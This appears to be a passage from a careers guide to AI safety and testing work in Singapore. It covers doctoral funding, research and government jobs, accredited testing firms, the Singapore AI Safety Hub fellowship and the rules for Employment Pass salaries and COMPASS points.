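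The programme's main research call last opened in July and August 2024, according to AI Singapore's *AI Research Grant Call 2024* (2024). AI Singapore invited applications for doctoral fellowships in 2026 (AI Singapore, 2026). It also runs joint calls with other countries under national agreements, and AI Singapore's *International Grant Calls* lists a call with South Korea as the current one. A team in Thailand or Indonesia would presumably need its government to reach a similar agreement first.

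The National University of Singapore (NUS) opened a smaller call in September 2026, the NUS Artificial Intelligence Institute's *Seed Grant Call*. It offered up to S$250,000 over two years, listed "Responsible and Safe AI" among its subjects, and closed on 6 November. Only full-time NUS faculty could apply, which excluded visiting and research staff. Winners must seek outside funding worth at least ten times their seed grant within 24 months. A professor who wins one may therefore be planning a much larger team, and contacting them early could help.

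Private funders can be less tied to universities. In *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026), the Astralis Foundation invited proposals from researchers, writers, builders and conveners on how countries other than the United States and China can help make AI safe. The foundation had about $10 million to give, mostly in grants of $100,000 to $2 million, and named independent evaluation of AI as one role for such countries. Applications closed on 23 October 2026. The foundation expected to make final decisions within eight weeks, so funded projects could start recruiting in early 2027.

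## Posts, doctoral places and related employers

The three ways into the institute's work are a doctorate at NTU, a research fellowship at the Digital Trust Centre (DTC), and a job at IMDA. The doctorate is usually the realistic option for a foreigner with only a first degree, because the DTC's fellowships require a PhD and IMDA's red-teaming post requires five years' experience.

### Doctoral funding at NTU

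The Digital Trust Centre's DTC Research Scholarship covers tuition and a monthly stipend. It carries no bond, so graduates do not have to work in Singapore afterwards. The award initially lasts one year and is renewable annually for up to four years, as long as the student makes good progress and funding is available. International students must also teach or supervise laboratory sessions.

The drawback is the subject, AI in building and construction. Only one of the four research plans, the one on AI agents, has an investigator from the DTC, its director Lam Kwok Yan. Agents that place orders or share documents on a building project could leak data or exceed their permissions. The institute already tests for these problems, so a thesis here could count as safety research, but it could also be about making agents more useful to builders. The scholarship notice gives only the topic, so candidates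 should ask Lam which he has in mind.

The other three plans, on low-carbon buildings and prefabricated construction, are less relevant to evaluation work. Students on these would probably learn a good deal of applied machine learning, but would need a side project on language models to be convincing candidates for an evaluation job.

AI Singapore funds a doctoral fellowship that pays more and allows topics closer to AI safety. Students can hold it at NTU's computing college, among other places. One of the fellowship's five themes is trustworthy and explainable AI, which includes building safe systems and assessing whether a system is safe, fair and robust.

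| | DTC scholarship | AI Singapore fellowship |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly stipend for foreigners | S$3,000 | Up to S$6,300 |
| For permanent residents | S$3,400 | Up to S$6,500 |
| For citizens | S$3,800 | Up to S$6,700 |
| Maximum length | Four years | Four years |
| Work obligation afterwards | None | Two years for foreigners |
| Required papers | None specified | At least four as main author |

DTC scholars may get up to S$500 a month more once they pass their qualifying examination. Without that increase, a foreign student would receive S$144,000 over four years, compared with up to S$302,400 from AI Singapore.

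In return, foreign fellows must work for two years at local or international companies registered in Singapore. Periods of unemployment do not count towards the two years. IMDA is a statutory board, not a company, so anyone who hopes to work there should ask in advance whether the job would count.

AI Singapore gives priority to citizens, permanent residents and applicants from ASEAN countries. It requires at least an upper second-class honours degree or equivalent, and favours people with first-author papers, research experience or strong references. It also assesses the supervisor, and may reject applicants whose supervisor has not published in leading AI venues in the past three years. The research has to be "fundamental" AI, so a proposal to run existing safety tests in Thai would probably fail, but one for a new way to measure whether safety training carries over between languages would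 have a better chance.

The last call ran from 6 February to 15 April 2026. If the next one follows the same calendar, it will overlap with admissions for August 2027, since the DTC advises applying to NTU at least four months before the intake. Students who have already started a doctorate can switch to AI Singapore's fellowship if they have at least two years left and their current scholarship allows it. A student could therefore start on the DTC scholarship and switch later, but should get the university's agreement first.

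### Research fellowships at the DTC

The DTC post closest to the institute's mission was for a fellow in "multi-modal model testing", or testing models that handle images or sound as well as text. The advertisement, Nanyang Technological University's *Research Fellow (Computer Science/ Engineering)* (2025), ran from February to May 2025. The fellow would design tests for AI systems, work on machine unlearning and publish in leading conferences and journals. Applicants needed a doctorate in computing, engineering or a related field, good Python skills, and a background in generative AI and AI safety.

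Job titles at the centre are a poor guide to the work. A "Trust Technologies" post that NTU advertised in July 2025 had the same duties as the testing post, while the 2026 post on trust technologies focuses more on privacy. NTU also advertised in 2026 for a fellow to develop forensic tools against money laundering. Applicants can learn more by reading the list of duties and asking which project funds the post.

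None of these advertisements gives the salary or the length of the contract. The best comparison is an advertisement from another NTU group, Nanyang Technological University's *Postdoctoral Research Fellowship Positions in Probabilistic Programming / AI Safety / Statistical ML* (2025), posted in May 2025 by Luke Ong, dean of the computing college. It offered two-year posts at S$8,000 to S$12,000 a month. That range also covers senior research fellows, so someone fresh from a doctorate should expect the lower part of it. The DTC may pay differently, and a two-year contract there starting in early 2027 would outlast the centre's core grant.

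The DTC also employs research engineers. These posts may not require a doctorate, so people with a master's degree and good software skills may want to ask about them.

### Jobs at IMDA

IMDA's technical post, *Research Engineer (AI Red Team)*, is in the Labs division of its BizTech Group. IMDA asks for at least five years' experience in AI, privacy technology or cybersecurity, and for experience of turning new technologies into products. It does not specify a degree. The engineer builds prototype tools for testing AI systems, documents them and helps turn them into usable products. The job also includes writing blogs and papers and speaking at research forums, but a researcher who wants mainly to publish would do better at the university.

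The policy posts require less technical depth and, at the most senior level, much more experience. IMDA's *Manager / Senior Manager (AI Governance)* is a fixed-term job for people with at least three years in a similar role, and is open to lawyers as well as computer scientists. The work includes policy on AI testing and partnerships with other governments. IMDA's *Deputy Director, AI Governance and Safety*, which closed in June 2026, required 15 years' experience, eight of them in management. The deputy director's duties include supporting the growth of the Singapore AISI and coordinating joint testing with the Network.

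IMDA has also recruited a manager to prepare public funding programmes for AI and trust technologies and to arrange collaborations with universities. The job offers unusual influence over which research gets funded at places like the DTC.

Recent graduates have fewer options. IMDA's *AI Engineer (Compliance Solutions), Traineeship [GRIT@Gov]*, which closed in January 2026, offered work adapting and testing language models for compliance tasks. Only citizens and permanent residents could apply.

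Foreigners can apply for ordinary government jobs. Careers@Gov's *Does the Singapore Public Service employ non-Singaporeans?* says they generally fill roles where local skills are scarce. Careers@Gov's *Early Careers* gives engineering and information technology as examples, and says the employer must be able to manage any security concerns. A foreigner therefore has a plausible case for a red-teaming engineer post, but is much less likely to become deputy director, since that post calls for "excellent political sensitivity" and a strong grasp of domestic priorities.

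The same rule applies to internships, which government agencies typically post three to six months before the start date. An intern helped build the first prototype of Moonshot, so an internship at IMDA can involve the institute's real work. For foreign undergraduates, it is also the only route into the agency that does not require years of experience.

### Other public employers

People elsewhere in Singapore's public sector also test AI models, and some of their jobs are closer to language-model safety than a typical DTC post is.

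AI Singapore advertised in May 2026 for an *AI Engineer (Safety)* to work on its SEA-LION models. The post offered S$7,000 to S$10,000 a month. The engineer would build safeguards and study how models fail in the region's languages, including in text that mixes two of them. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, five to seven years of related work, leading publications, and fluency in English and another Southeast Asian language. The advertisement named NTU as AI Singapore's host, although the fellowship guidelines from February name the National University of Singapore. The vacancy has closed, but it shows that a safety job can formally require a regional language.

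GovTech, the agency that builds the government's digital services, has a Responsible AI team. The team tests language models and agents, trains models to behave better and builds guardrails, which are filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. Its *Data Scientist, Responsible AI (AI Practice)* post has no minimum requirement for degrees or years of experience. Applicants need to have taken data science projects from planning to deployment, and the team strongly prefers people who have tested models for jailbreaks or built guardrails, even informally. The post suits self-taught candidates better than any post at the DTC. They could start by studying the team's open-source work, such as RabakBench and LionGuard, and publishing their own tests.

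Another option for established researchers is A*STAR, the government research agency that runs two of the DTC-linked projects. Its post *Scientist, Computing & Intelligence, IAIC* (2026) covers robustness, hallucination, interpretability and alignment. It requires a doctorate and a strong publication record in AI safety.

HTX, the home affairs ministry's technology agency, asks for less experience. Its *Lead Engineer/Engineer, AI Safety and Security, AI R&D, xCyber* post, which closed in April 2026, required two to five years' experience in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. The engineer would test models, attack them to find weaknesses and install protective tools. New staff start on a two-year contract and can later become permanent. Because HTX serves the police and other security services, foreigners may find its security concerns harder to satisfy than GovTech's.

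### The accredited testing firms

Private companies also test AI systems commercially. On 14 October 2026 the AI Verify Foundation launched the AI Tester Accreditation Programme for them. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) names the first five firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, assessors check whether a firm can perform the specific tests it sells, using guidelines such as IMDA's starter kit for applications built on language models. They also look at the firm's finances, track record and capacity. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. It covers only the types of testing the firm has demonstrated, and does not certify that the systems the firm tests are safe.

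The scheme accredits firms, not individuals, but it helps job seekers by identifying employers that do real technical testing and showing what skills those employers need. An applicant who has worked through the starter kit on a sample application can present the results at an interview as relevant evidence. The work is likely to involve testing customers' chatbots and agents before launch and writing reports for clients, with fewer papers. The foundation says specialist testing services are still scarce, so experienced testers may be in demand, but it gives no hiring figures.

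### The Singapore AI Safety Hub and other private organisations

The Singapore AI Safety Hub (SASH), which brings together people who work on AI safety in the city, is separate from the Singapore AISI. It has just completed its first residential fellowship, *The Singapore AI Safety Fellowship*, which ran from 21 September to 4 December 2026. The fellowship offered S$5,000 a month, housing, travel to and from Singapore, and up to US$30,000 of computing per project. Each fellow had a mentor from a pool that included researchers at Oxford, the National University of Singapore, and Tsinghua and Fudan in China.

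The subjects included loss of control and the governance of agents, so the fellowship was closer to concerns about catastrophic risk than most work at the DTC. Fellows could produce a paper, a policy brief or a blog post. SASH wanted people with a strong technical record, so the programme suits researchers moving from another field but not complete beginners. SASH called this cohort "inaugural", so another may follow.

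Some members of the hub work for international safety organisations. Speakers at its launch party came from Truthful AI, FAR.AI and Apart Research, according to SASH. FAR.AI, an AI safety research non-profit, chose Singapore for its first office abroad and plans to make it the centre of its work in Asia (*FAR.AI establishes first international office in Singapore*). Researchers at such organisations can work on advanced AI without the DTC's obligations to industry and digital trust.

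Anthropic's new office is less promising for researchers at present. Koh reported that on 14 October 2026, the day the office opened, the company listed 12 local vacancies in sales, marketing, recruitment and finance. The company would not give its planned headcount, so research jobs may come later, but that possibility is not a good reason to move to Singapore.

### Which work pass each person needs

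Foreign doctoral students live in Singapore on a Student's Pass. According to the Ministry of Manpower, full-time NTU students who hold one may work up to 16 hours a week during term without a separate work pass, and may also work in vacations. Internships that count towards the degree are also exempt. These exemptions apply only to students enrolled at listed institutions in Singapore, so someone visiting from a university in Hanoi does not qualify. Once the Student's Pass expires after graduation, an employer has to apply for a work pass for the graduate.

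Research fellows and engineers would normally need an Employment Pass, the main pass for foreign professionals. The job must pay at least a minimum that rises with age, and the minimum goes up on 1 January 2027. Ministry of Manpower's *Eligibility for Employment Pass* gives these monthly figures for new applications outside financial services:

| Age | Until the end of 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
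|---|---|---|
| 25 | S$6,064 | S$6,500 |
| 30 | S$7,223 | S$7,750 |
| 35 | S$8,382 | S$9,000 |
| 40 | S$9,541 | S$10,250 |

The bottom of Ong's pay band, S$8,000, will meet the new minimum only for foreign candidates aged 31 or younger. A 33-year-old would need S$8,500. AI Singapore's lowest figure, S$7,000, would be enough only up to the age of 27, and few people that young have a doctorate and five years' experience. SASH's stipend is below the minimum at any age, so foreign applicants to a future round should ask which pass the hub arranges.

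Most applications must also score 40 points on a test called COMPASS. There are four main criteria, each worth 0, 10 or 20 points:

- the salary compared with those of local professionals in the same sector
- the candidate's qualifications
- the share of the employer's professional staff who have the candidate's nationality, with more points for a smaller share
- the share of local people among the employer's professional staff, compared with its sector.

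There are bonus points for jobs on an official shortage list and for employers in certain government programmes.

Suppose a small testing firm wants to hire a 30-year-old Indonesian in 2027 for S$8,500 a month. That is above the minimum salary, but People Matters reports that a 30-year-old in the information and communications sector will need S$9,226 to earn any salary points. A firm with fewer than 25 professional staff gets 10 points by default on each of the two staffing criteria, and an ordinary degree adds 10 more, so the application fails with 30 points. Raising the salary to S$9,226 would bring the total to 40, as would a degree from a university on the ministry's top-tier list or a job that qualifies for the shortage bonus.

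At a large employer such as NTU, the nationality criterion can make a difference. Candidates whose nationality makes up under 5% of the professional staff get 20 points, and those whose nationality makes up 25% or more get none. A Laotian will probably score higher on this criterion than a Malaysian. The employer can check a candidate's likely score with the ministry's online tool before applying, and an applicant can reasonably ask for this before resigning from another job.

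Employers do not have to hire a foreigner who passes the test. They can limit an advertisement to citizens and permanent residents, as the Ministry of Manpower confirms in *Can a job advertisement on the MyCareersFuture specify Singaporeans and permanent residents*.

### Where former students and staff have gone

There is little public evidence about what people do after they leave the DTC. The centre aims to train 100 research and development specialists in digital trust, but does not appear to publish how many it has trained or where they work now.

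The Digital Trust Centre features testimonials from three doctoral scholars whose awards date from 2022. One hopes for an academic career and another has recently finished the doctorate, but none names a new employer. They describe their field as privacy or trusted and secure technology, and none mentions testing language models. The centre selected these accounts, and all three are positive about it, so they are no guide to typical outcomes. The scholars also began before the centre became the safety institute, so a student starting in 2027 might do quite different work.

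Applicants can get better evidence themselves. A prospective supervisor should be able to say where the last five students and fellows went, and how many now work on AI safety. Applicants can also look up the people named on the group's papers from three or four years ago, including those who left without finishing.
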